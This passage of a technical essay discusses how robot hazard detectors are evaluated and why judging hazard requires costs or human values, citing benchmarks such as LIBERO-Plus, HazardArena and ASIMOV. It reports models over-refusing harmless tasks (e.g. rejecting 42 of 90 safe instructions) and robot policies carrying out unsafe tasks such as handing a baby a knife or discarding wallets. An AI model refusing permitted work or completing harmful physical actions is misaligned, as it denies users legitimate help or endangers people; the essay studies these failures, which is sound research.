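False alarms on familiar scenes make the problem worse, and a test that includes only novel scenes doesn't count them. Suppose the detector in the delivery-robot example meets 100,000 scenes, of which 1,000 are novel and ten of those are hazardous. It raises about 59 alarms on the novel scenes. If its threshold also flags 1 per cent of familiar scenes, it raises another 990 alarms, all false, and fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

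A test set doesn't need 99 harmless scenes for every hazard. Evaluators can include extra hazards to measure t accurately, measure f on a separate set of harmless scenes, and then put both into the formula with a realistic value of π. This works only if the harmless scenes resemble those the robot will meet, because a detector that never raises an alarm for dim light may still raise one for every new sculpture.

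### Controlling the size of a change

Several large robotics benchmarks alter a task's conditions and record how often policies still succeed. These benchmarks are meant to test policies, but evaluators could also use them to test a detector by running it alongside a policy and comparing its alarms with whether the policy succeeded, as VLA-Scope did with its own shifted episodes.

The largest of these is *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, covering the same seven kinds of change that VLA-Scope distinguishes. Fei and colleagues sorted the variants into five levels of difficulty by how well four policies did on them. A level therefore measures how much a change disrupted those policies, not how large the change was. If an evaluator used the levels to match harmless and hazardous changes by size, the policies' failures would influence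 the matching. A better basis is the underlying settings, such as the camera's distance from the scene, which can be up to twice the usual, or its rotation, which can be between 2 and 10 degrees.

*RoboCasa-Shift* sets the size of each change independently of the policy. Its designers fixed three levels each for lighting, camera angle, blur and the robot's starting position, and checked them by rendering scenes before running any policy. Larger changes didn't always reduce success more. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees reduced success by 19 percentage points, but turning it by up to 10 degrees reduced it by only 14. With only 80 episodes per level, this difference could be due to chance.

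The levels are not comparable between kinds of change. The darkest lighting reduced success by only 2.5 points, while the strongest blur reduced it to zero, but blur might alter the image more. An evaluator could choose levels of dimming and blur that change the pixels by the same measured amount. That would come close to the matched test needed for surprise scores, although it would still use task failure as the measure of danger. The ImageNet-OOD benchmark also controlled new objects and new appearances separately, but it has no labels for danger.

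### Labels that expire

The same change can be harmless to one policy and disastrous for another. These are some of the success rates that Fei and colleagues measured:

| Change | OpenVLA | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |

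Part of the difference under new lighting comes from the cameras. OpenVLA has only an outside camera filming the scene. OpenVLA-OFT also has one on the robot's wrist, which is close to the objects and less affected by the light. With the outside view completely blacked out, three policies still succeeded between 43 and 67 per cent of the time. An alarm triggered by new lighting would usually be a correct warning of failure for OpenVLA but a false alarm for OpenVLA-OFT.

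A change can also seem harmless because a policy ignores the relevant input. Rewording the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 16 points. But when the instruction named a different object, success fell almost to zero, because the policy tended to carry out the original task. The first result alone would suggest that the policy coped well with unfamiliar language.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) used a labelling scheme that Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao had proposed in 2023, under which a detector should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it if the classifier is wrong. To make ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs, Baek, Park and colleagues showed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the room lights on or off and with many camera settings. Of the photographs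 taken with automatic exposure, the classifier ResNet-50 got about 68 per cent wrong, while a large version of DINOv2 got about 16 per cent wrong. A detector should therefore reject many more of these photographs when it is used with ResNet-50 than when it is used with DINOv2.

Scoring detectors on the classifier's errors changed their ranking. ViM, a newer method, was the best of five at detecting new kinds of object, but one of the two worst at detecting errors caused by light and camera settings. In the settings where the classifier was wrong most often, ViM tended to accept its answers. The simple uncertainty score, one of the oldest methods, did better. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that a test of OOD detection can't identify the best monitor for a model's errors.

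ImageNet-ES tests whether a detector can tell changes in light that disrupt a given classifier from changes the classifier tolerates. It can't measure whether an error would cause an accident, because a classifier takes no actions and every wrong answer counts equally. Its images are photographs of a screen, so they also lack the shadows and reflections of real objects.

Labels of this kind stop being valid when engineers replace or retrain the model. No policy that Fei and colleagues tested succeeded much more than half the time when the starting position changed. By October 2026, the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2 per cent of such episodes. A monitor that raised an alarm at every changed starting position would have correctly predicted failure about 93 per cent of the time for π₀, but only about 4 per cent of the time for the *ΔWAM* policy.

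Individual labels can change even when the overall success rate barely changes. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares new policies with baselines on 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus. In one comparison under camera changes, the new policy alone succeeded on 31 tasks and the baseline alone on 28, so 59 labels changed although the success totals differed by only three.

Some of those labels may have changed by chance, because each policy attempted each task only once. The LIBERO-Plus evaluation in *RoboSeed* (2026) also used one episode per variant. If a policy succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time, a single attempt will give the label "failure" one time in five. One episode per variant is enough to estimate a success rate over thousands of variants, but not to label each variant reliably.

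RoboCasa-Shift reduces this problem by pairing every altered episode with an ordinary one that has the same starting state and the same random seed for the policy. Even so, at each level of dimming, the two episodes had different outcomes in 12 to 18 of the 80 pairs. Some episodes failed only in dim light and others only in ordinary light, so the success rate hardly changed. Dim light should not be labeled a hazard in every episode that failed only in dim light, because a tiny early difference might have changed the outcome. Comparing failure rates over many seeds would give a better label. The benchmark's published results also cover only one policy, because two others were too unreliable in ordinary conditions to be worth testing.

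In simulation, engineers can update outdated labels by running the new policy on the same variants. For LIBERO-Plus, this takes 10,030 episodes at one run per variant, or 200,600 at 20 runs per variant.

### Recording harm and its timing

Most changes in these benchmarks are in place before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 22 kinds of change like this and adds 20 that begin during an episode, such as a moved target, a failed camera or an obstacle in the arm's path. Since the simulator controls when a change begins, an evaluator could measure how long a detector takes to respond. The timing of a change can also affect how often a policy succeeds. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 6 per cent of the time when the camera had moved before the start, and 61 per cent of the time when it moved during the task.

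Engineers can remove some of these dangers with a little training, which is another way a hazard label can become outdated. After π₀.₅ was trained on ten demonstrations of each of eight other tasks, its success rate with obstacles in its path rose from 20 to 96 per cent.

The benchmark also tested pausing after a change as a fallback. Pausing raised the success rates of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points but reduced OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. A correct alarm can therefore help one policy and hinder another, even if both respond in the same way.

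LIBERO-Pro2.0 can show which unexpected events stop a policy from finishing its task, but it isn't designed to measure harm. It scores only task success, so an episode could count as a success even if the arm hit something on the way. When an object is dropped, the simulator doesn't simulate the fall but moves the object to a safe place within reach. The designers deliberately kept mass, friction and stiffness constant, so the benchmark leaves out dangers like the wet floor and the heavy box.

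Labels for individual changes can also be wrong when changes are combined. Five policies each succeeded 87 to 99 per cent of the time when an object had a new colour, and 70 to 88 per cent of the time when it had to fit through an opening of a different size, but only 9 to 13 per cent of the time when both changes occurred together. A test that labelled the new colour harmless based on the first result would be wrong when the opening size also changed.

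RoboCasa-Shift records which stage of a task the robot reached. The strongest blur made every robot that would otherwise have succeeded fail before completing the first stage, so an alarm halfway through the task would have come too late. But the records don't show when the failure began or whether it did any damage. HomeSafe-Bench, a test of vision-language models, marks the moment when harm becomes unavoidable, but it has no safe videos for measuring false alarms directly.

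### What driving datasets label

Many driving datasets label unusual objects, whether or not they are dangerous. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) groups several of them, including LostAndFound, RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes, under anomalies of semantic category. Fishyscapes even excludes images in which the anomaly was a child or a bicycle. Both are common in traffic, so excluding them makes sense for testing whether a detector finds unfamiliar kinds of object, but a child in the road is among the most serious hazards a car can meet.

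AnoVox, the largest synthetic dataset for driving anomalies, has a similar aim. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight methods that mark the unusual parts of an image, and found that such methods work well on road scenes. This shows that they can locate objects absent from their training data, but not whether the car needed to brake for those objects or whether the warning would have come in time.

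The COOOL dataset focuses more directly on hazards. According to *2COOOL* (2025), it contains more than 200 dashcam videos in which people have marked both common and uncommon hazards, from ordinary cars to kangaroos, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Evaluators can use it to test whether a detector finds hazards in real footage, including familiar ones that a surprise score would miss. But because each video only records what happened to one driver, evaluators can't find out whether a different policy would have crashed, or how late it could have braked.

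Another approach is to calculate danger from the car's motion. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) labels an object as harmful if its base overlaps enough with the area the car is about to enter. The label depends on the car's speed and steering, so the same parked van can be harmful to one car but not to another. The same rule applies to familiar and unfamiliar objects, which keeps danger separate from novelty. However, position alone doesn't distinguish a plastic bag from a rock of the same size, and the calculation doesn't test whether the car would have avoided the object anyway.

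*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels simulated drives by whether the car crashed or left the road. Outcomes are the right basis for labeling hazards, although these labels leave out near misses. To produce enough crashes, the researchers varied the traffic density and added noise to an expert driver's actions. Some of the crashes may therefore result from bad driving in familiar conditions. To test for hazardous novelty, evaluators would have to keep the driver's policy fixed and change only the conditions.

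## Whether judging hazard requires goals and values

Haider and colleagues had to decide which drops counted as critical before they could grade the alarms in the pick-and-place test. Every test of hazard detection depends on a similar decision about which outcomes are bad. A short argument shows that every hazard detector also needs such a decision, although one that didn't would be easier to build and would work in any robot.

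### The swapped-costs argument

Suppose a delivery robot and a demolition robot each meet a sheet of plate glass across a corridor for the first time. They have identical cameras and the same world model, which correctly predicts that driving on will break the glass with a probability of 0.9. For the delivery robot, broken glass has a loss of 1 and intact glass has a loss of 0. The demolition robot's job is to clear the corridor, so its losses are reversed. If the maximum acceptable expected loss is 0.5 for both robots, driving on is hazardous for the delivery robot, whose expected loss is 0.9, and harmless for the demolition robot, whose expected loss is 0.1.

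The labels swap like this whenever one agent's costs mirror the other's. Let C₁(o) be the first agent's cost for outcome o, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C₂(o) = 1 − C₁(o). For any observation x,

E[C₂ | x] = 1 − E[C₁ | x],

so if one agent's expected cost is above 0.5, the other's is below it. A detector that receives only x gives both agents the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Its average accuracy across the two is therefore 50 per cent. A sharper camera or a better world model wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the predictions are correct.

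Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a more realistic example in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but it is wrong for a robot butler clearing a dining table.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument proves that a measure of how bad outcomes are has to come from somewhere other than observations and predictions. It doesn't prove that this measure has to be elaborate, let alone that the robot needs a full model of human values. In the glass example, the delivery robot needs only the added information that broken glass is worse than intact glass.

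Two agents also rarely need opposite labels in every scene. If their correct labels differ in a share q of scenes, and both agents meet these scenes equally often, a shared detector can be right up to 1 − q/2 of the time. That limit is 50 per cent if the labels differ in every scene and 97.5 per cent if they differ in one scene in 20. Delivery and demolition robots, for example, both have to avoid hitting people, so they could share a detector for people in their path.

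A scene can also contain clues to how bad it would be to break something. Hard hats and dust sheets, for example, suggest that breaking things is part of the job. But a detector that relies on such clues can only estimate the harm, and it will wrongly treat breakage as acceptable when the delivery robot takes a parcel to a building site.

Some detectors seem to need no cost function because an engineer has already supplied one indirectly. Choosing a threshold for the alarm rule means deciding how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. Whoever fills a store of safe experience decides which trips were safe. Using a surprise score as a hazard alarm also implies a cost function, one that treats unfamiliarity itself as the harm. In practice, engineers can supply as little as the robot's existing task score or as much as human judgement learned from large amounts of data.

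### The task's own cost

The easiest option is to use the cost function engineers have already written for the robot's task. This works well when failing and doing harm are the same thing, as when a drone has to cross a room without hitting anything, but badly when the robot can succeed at its task and still do harm, as the arm sometimes did in the pick-and-place test.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. It has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. Each unsafe task has safe twins that require much the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one.

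The researchers trained four VLA policies on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them on both those tasks and their unsafe counterparts. As the policies improved on the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. By the end of training, π₀ completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the unsafe ones. It reached a point where harm was imminent in 61 per cent of the unsafe episodes, so many of its failures came from poor execution rather than refusal.

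Tests on a real robot arm gave similar results over 100 trials of each instruction. The tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous objects and a soft mannequin for a baby. The arm completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. A measure based only on task success would count handing a baby a knife as a success.

HazardArena does not directly test whether a detector can tell hazardous novelty from harmless novelty. The policies had trained on the safe twins but not on the unsafe ones, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar instruction could score well. A fair test would also need safe twins that were absent from training.

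### A fixed list of physical harms

Engineers can add the harms that the task's cost function leaves out, such as collision, injury and breakage. People broadly agree that these are bad, and robots can measure many of them with force or distance sensors. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes a scale for grading these harms. Grade S4 includes minor injury, minor damage and an imminent risk that calls for intervention. Grade S5 covers death, severe injury and comparably severe, irreversible physical harm.

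Some entries on such a list require very little knowledge of what people want. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's reasoning model for robots can safely stop a robot if someone comes too close. The same rule could hinder a robot whose job is to hand people cups.

A list of physical harms such as collisions, breakage and injury would miss a robot throwing someone's wallet in the bin. In Chen and colleagues' tests with the real arm, π₀ threw valuables away in 41 per cent of trials, almost the same as its 42 per cent success rate on the safe versions of that task. Adding "loss of property" to the list would help only if the robot could tell property from rubbish. The list can also cause false alarms, for example when a demolition robot breaks what it is supposed to break.

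### Irreversibility and lost options

A more general approach is to penalise actions that are hard to undo instead of listing harms. Breaking a vase is irreversible, and spilling coffee into a laptop may be too. Researchers developed several such penalties to stop agents from causing side effects that their task's reward doesn't account for.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many situations an action puts out of reach. In a simple form, it compares acting with waiting:

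(1/N) Σₛ max(0, R_wait(s) − R_act(s)),

where s runs over N possible states of the world. R is 1 if the agent can reach a state at once, falls as the state takes longer to reach, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it.

Suppose a vase stands in the delivery robot's way. The robot can be on either side of it, and the vase can be intact or broken, which gives four states. If the robot waits, it can still reach all four. If we ignore travel time, R is 1 for every reachable state. Driving through the vase makes the two states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Driving around it has a penalty of zero.

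Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

(1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still achieve side goal i after taking action a in state s. The side goals don't have to be things people care about, and can even be random. Suppose one is to reach the end of the corridor and the other is to put the vase on a shelf. Driving through the vase might leave the first value unchanged and cut the second from 0.6 to zero, for a penalty of 0.3.

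A runtime monitor could calculate either penalty for the predicted result of carrying on and raise an alarm if the penalty exceeded some threshold. It might then recognise a broken vase as a hazard even if nobody had listed vases. But neither penalty reflects how much anyone cares about a change. Breaking an empty bottle on its way to be recycled would get the same reachability penalty as breaking the vase. If the robot parked in front of a fire exit, the reachability penalty would be small because the robot could easily move away again, though that might be too late in a fire. If rolling over someone's foot didn't affect either of the robot's side goals, the second penalty would be zero.

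Engineers could give more weight to some states or choose side goals that involve people. Both would improve the results by adding information about what people value. Someone also has to choose which features of the world its state includes. If the state includes the exact position of every speck of dust, almost everything the robot does is irreversible.

### Written rules

People can state values directly in language. Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model then judges whether an instruction breaks any of them.

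The researchers built part of their benchmark, ASIMOV, from photographs of everyday robot work. They used a VLM to propose a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator to add it. The VLM then generated several contexts for each picture, with desirable and undesirable instructions, and rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. Another part of ASIMOV consists of short scenarios based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In total, ASIMOV has nearly three million instructions in more than 500,000 situations. People labelled 1,140 of the instructions in the validation set, which the researchers used to score the models.

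They tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also repeated the tests with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still strictly following any constitution. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the human labels:

| Constitution | Ordinary prompt | Reversed values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
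| Short "good person" constitution, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, even the better constitutions improved agreement by only about five percentage points, and that gain is exaggerated because the best of 339 were picked using the same questions that measured it. Most of the judgement evidently came from the model, which had learned much about human preferences before it was given any rules.

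The reversed prompt is a rough experimental version of the swapped-costs argument. The scenes and instructions stayed the same, but agreement without a constitution fell by 50 points. The long constitution prevented most of that fall, which suggests that detailed rules can supply values the model lacks. Part of the difference comes from the questions, though, because the model had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable when it had no constitution, and whether the instruction broke a rule, a more factual question, when it had one. The long constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, which makes it slow to process and hard for people to check.

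Rules go wrong in cases their writers did not foresee. In a live demonstration, the model rejected cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items. To fix such failures, the researchers have a language model generate a situation in which a rule fails and then amend the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version is meant to minimise harm. Five rounds of amendments raised average agreement across the two prompts from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent for one 32-rule constitution, but ten rounds lowered it from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent for Asimov's Three Laws.

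Another remedy is to write rules for the particular room. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) starts with six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone and keeping exits clear. A language model turns them into conditional rules about the objects present. For instance, a rule against touching people while holding a knife still allows the robot to help someone up when it isn't holding one. The system also discards rules that would make a legitimate part of the task impossible, so the model still has to judge which parts are legitimate.

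### Hazards between pairs of objects

Learned human judgement can also guide a robot without a written rule for each case. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, use a VLM to work out which objects a robot arm should keep apart. Their example is moving a cup of coffee next to a laptop. A standard obstacle-avoidance system might carry the cup over the laptop, because nothing would collide. Their system works in five steps:

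1. The VLM receives the instruction and an image of the scene. If the task would lead to harm that can't be undone, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave, the VLM rejects it.
2. Otherwise, it names pairs of objects and the position to avoid. For the coffee, the output is the cup, the laptop, a spill hazard and "avoid above".
3. Another model outlines the objects, and a depth camera locates them in three dimensions. The system extends the laptop's shape upwards into a pillar.
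4. It smooths the pillar into a density ρ and calculates Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ, where ρ_ref is the density at the pillar's surface and κ sets how far its influence extends. Γ is below 1 inside the pillar, 1 at its surface and above 1 outside.
5. The robot's controller uses the lowest Γ at any of several points on a box around the cup to steer the whole cup round the pillar.

The region depends on the task as well as the scene. If the robot carries a dry cube past the same laptop, there should be no pillar. The researchers tested the system in simulation on three avoidable hazards and three safe variants, with about ten random arrangements of each and three runs per arrangement. A run counted as a safe success if the robot finished the task without entering a hazardous region:

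| Task | Obstacle avoidance only | Risk fields |
|---|---|---|
| Moving coffee next to a laptop | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Opening a drawer near a plant | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Moving raw steak to a chopping board | 0.0% | 57.6% |
| Safe variants, average | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| All six, average | 51.7% | 81.4% |

On a real robot arm, the system moved the coffee safely in all five attempts and the steak in four of five. Obstacle avoidance alone succeeded safely in one of five attempts at each task. These figures measure whether the object entered a hazardous region, not whether anything spilled.

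The system can still be wrong about what matters. It would presumably steer coffee around a broken laptop due to be scrapped, unless someone mentioned the scrapping in the instruction. It also relies on one image from the start of the task. The researchers leave hazards that grow over time, or that depend on earlier actions, to future work.

Another way to add human judgement is to train the policy to refuse. Chen and colleagues mixed demonstrations of refusal with the safe demonstrations. On the real robot arm, this cut the share of unsafe tasks the policy completed from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent and left success on the safe tasks about the same. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that looked or sounded alike, such as handing a baby a toy or a dangerous object. The policy may therefore have learned to recognise particular objects and phrases more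 than their consequences.

Without such training, refusals can be rare. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a benchmark that repeatedly gave three models control of real robot arms and asked them to do five dangerous tasks. The models gave 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of them came from one model refusing one task.

### Consequences or alarming words

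A language model could correctly judge a situation hazardous because it has worked out the consequences, or because words such as "knife" and "fire" often appear near accounts of accidents. Both explanations predict the same answer when a robot is about to hand a baby a knife. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the wording suggests danger but the consequences are harmless, or the reverse.

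Chen and colleagues' tests of a separate VLM as a safety judge give some support to the second explanation. Given both the instruction and an image, Qwen3-VL-32B detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the property hazards. Words like "wallet" and "ring" don't suggest danger, even when the robot is about to throw the object away. The judge also flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. However, it may have applied a definition of hazard limited to physical danger, which would explain the missed property hazards better than the wording does.

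The judge depended heavily on the instruction. Given only text, it detected 92 per cent of hazards and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of safe tasks, compared with 24 per cent and 13 per cent when given only images. Some of this dependence is reasonable, because an image of a phone and a cooktop doesn't show where the robot is about to put the phone.

The balance between instruction and image can change when the model receives a series of images. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models chose the right response to a situation, identified the risk and proposed a workable next step. On tasks with a single image, GPT-5.6 Sol got all three right 50.3 per cent of the time with the full input, 32.3 per cent with only the instruction and 13.2 per cent with only the image. On tasks with several images in order, it scored 57.4 per cent with the full input, 22.2 per cent with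 only the instruction and 30.7 per cent with only the images. Shuffling the earlier images lowered its full-input score by 13 points, so the model was using the order of events, which simple word association would not require.

Excessive caution doesn't always come from alarming words either. When Sosa Guzmán and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the instruction, it rejected 42 of 90 safe tasks, although the instructions were as mild as moving a cube next to a laptop. With an image added, it rejected 49. It rejected none when the researchers also gave it separate functions for rejecting a task and for avoiding a position. GPT-6 made no false rejections in a similar comparison, even without these functions. Some models may therefore be more likely to refuse when a prompt gives them no clear way to proceed carefully.

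*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* separates recognising a danger from predicting how an action would affect it. Three leading models of 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best result was 74 per cent when models were asked whether a proposed action would remove, reduce, increase or not change the risk. Both questions had four possible answers. The models were better at naming a danger than at judging what would make it worse, which a monitor needs to do.

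The reversed-values experiment offers further but ambiguous evidence. The model's agreement with people fell to 33.6 per cent, and would have fallen to 16.4 per cent if the model had reversed every verdict. The model could therefore largely apply different values to the same scenes, but a model that relied on alarming words could also reverse its answers on request.

### When people disagree

Most of these tests use human labels as the standard, but people don't always agree about what is dangerous. Cui and colleagues had five experts and an AI model review 1,697 examples. The experts re-examined 152 of them, then revised 71 and removed 65. Three other experts later labelled 320 examples without knowing the official labels. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences. Their majority verdict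 differed from the official label for 6.0 per cent of the single images and 8.3 per cent of the sequences.

Disagreement on this scale probably doesn't explain the models' caution, since the closed models in the study restricted between 26 and 75 per cent of safe tasks. But the reviewers were specialists with written definitions, and people who share a building with a robot might disagree more.

Benchmarks often remove disputed cases. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* used five raters for each video and kept only videos where at least 60 per cent of them agreed and their estimates of the last moment to intervene had a standard deviation below one second. Removing unclear cases makes the scores easier to interpret, but also makes them weak evidence of how a detector would handle the disputed situations a robot will meet. Some disagreement remains even in the videos that are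 kept, because a model that matches a three-to-two majority still disagrees with two of the five raters.

Some disagreements about hazard are about facts. If one person thinks a wet floor is slippery and another thinks it has dried, measuring the friction could settle the matter. Other disagreements are about what counts as harm or how much risk to accept. In Sermanet and colleagues' demonstration, the model refused to cut an egg because a rule forbade harming living things. The researchers don't count this as a plain error, since some people do object to using animals for food. Two people can also agree that a robot has a 2 per cent chance of crashing and still disagree about whether that is acceptable. No sensor can settle these disagreements, which are smaller versions of the one in the swapped-costs argument.

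A majority vote can also hide how much is at stake for a minority, and choosing to average losses instead is itself a value judgement. Suppose four people in five don't mind if a robot blocks a ramp, but the fifth uses a wheelchair and would suffer a loss of 1,000. A majority vote labels the blocked ramp harmless. The average loss is 200, so if the loss from a false alarm is 1, the alarm rule raises an alarm whenever the probability of blocking the ramp is above 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent.

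Sermanet and colleagues recommend that each site edit its own constitution. Freezing whenever people are nearby might suit a factory robot but would make a hospital robot useless. One generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most buildings but might be appropriate in some healthcare settings. Robots can also refer unclear cases to a person. Parada describes a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether a model asks for human help when it is uncertain.

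### World models without language

A world model that has never learned from text can still support hazard detection if people supply the costs in another form. One way is to train a cost predictor, ĉ, on recordings that people have labelled. The world model predicts the next H states, ŝ₁ to ŝ_H, and the monitor adds up their costs:

ĉ(ŝ₁) + ĉ(ŝ₂) + … + ĉ(ŝ_H).

It raises an alarm if the total is too high. SafeLoop's hazard predictor works similarly. The labels could come from collisions, emergency stops, complaints, or moments when a remote operator took control. Hospital reports would be harder to use because they describe accidents in words, without sensor data.

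People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to put a number on one. Engineers can show them pairs of predicted videos, A and B, and fit the cost predictor so that

P(A is worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ĉ(A) − ĉ(B))).

If nearly everyone says that hitting a person is worse than hitting a box, the predictor learns a large gap between their costs. With a gap of 2, about 88 per cent of answers should favour hitting the box. These answers give the monitor human values even though the model contains no language.

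Keeping predictions and costs separate would let the delivery and demolition robots share a world model while using different cost predictors. A change of job would then require new labels but not a new model of how glass breaks. However, like a value function, the cost predictor would fail to detect the danger of a wet floor if the world model predicted normal braking.

The harder problem is that labelled examples may not cover every object that matters. A wallet falling into a bin moves much like a piece of rubbish, and the predicted images differ only in the appearance of a small object. Labelled examples can teach the predictor that losing a wallet is bad, but it may still let the robot throw away a passport or a hearing aid. A language model's training text probably includes accounts of people losing all three, but the detection rate for property hazards in HazardArena was zero, so this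 knowledge doesn't guarantee an alarm.
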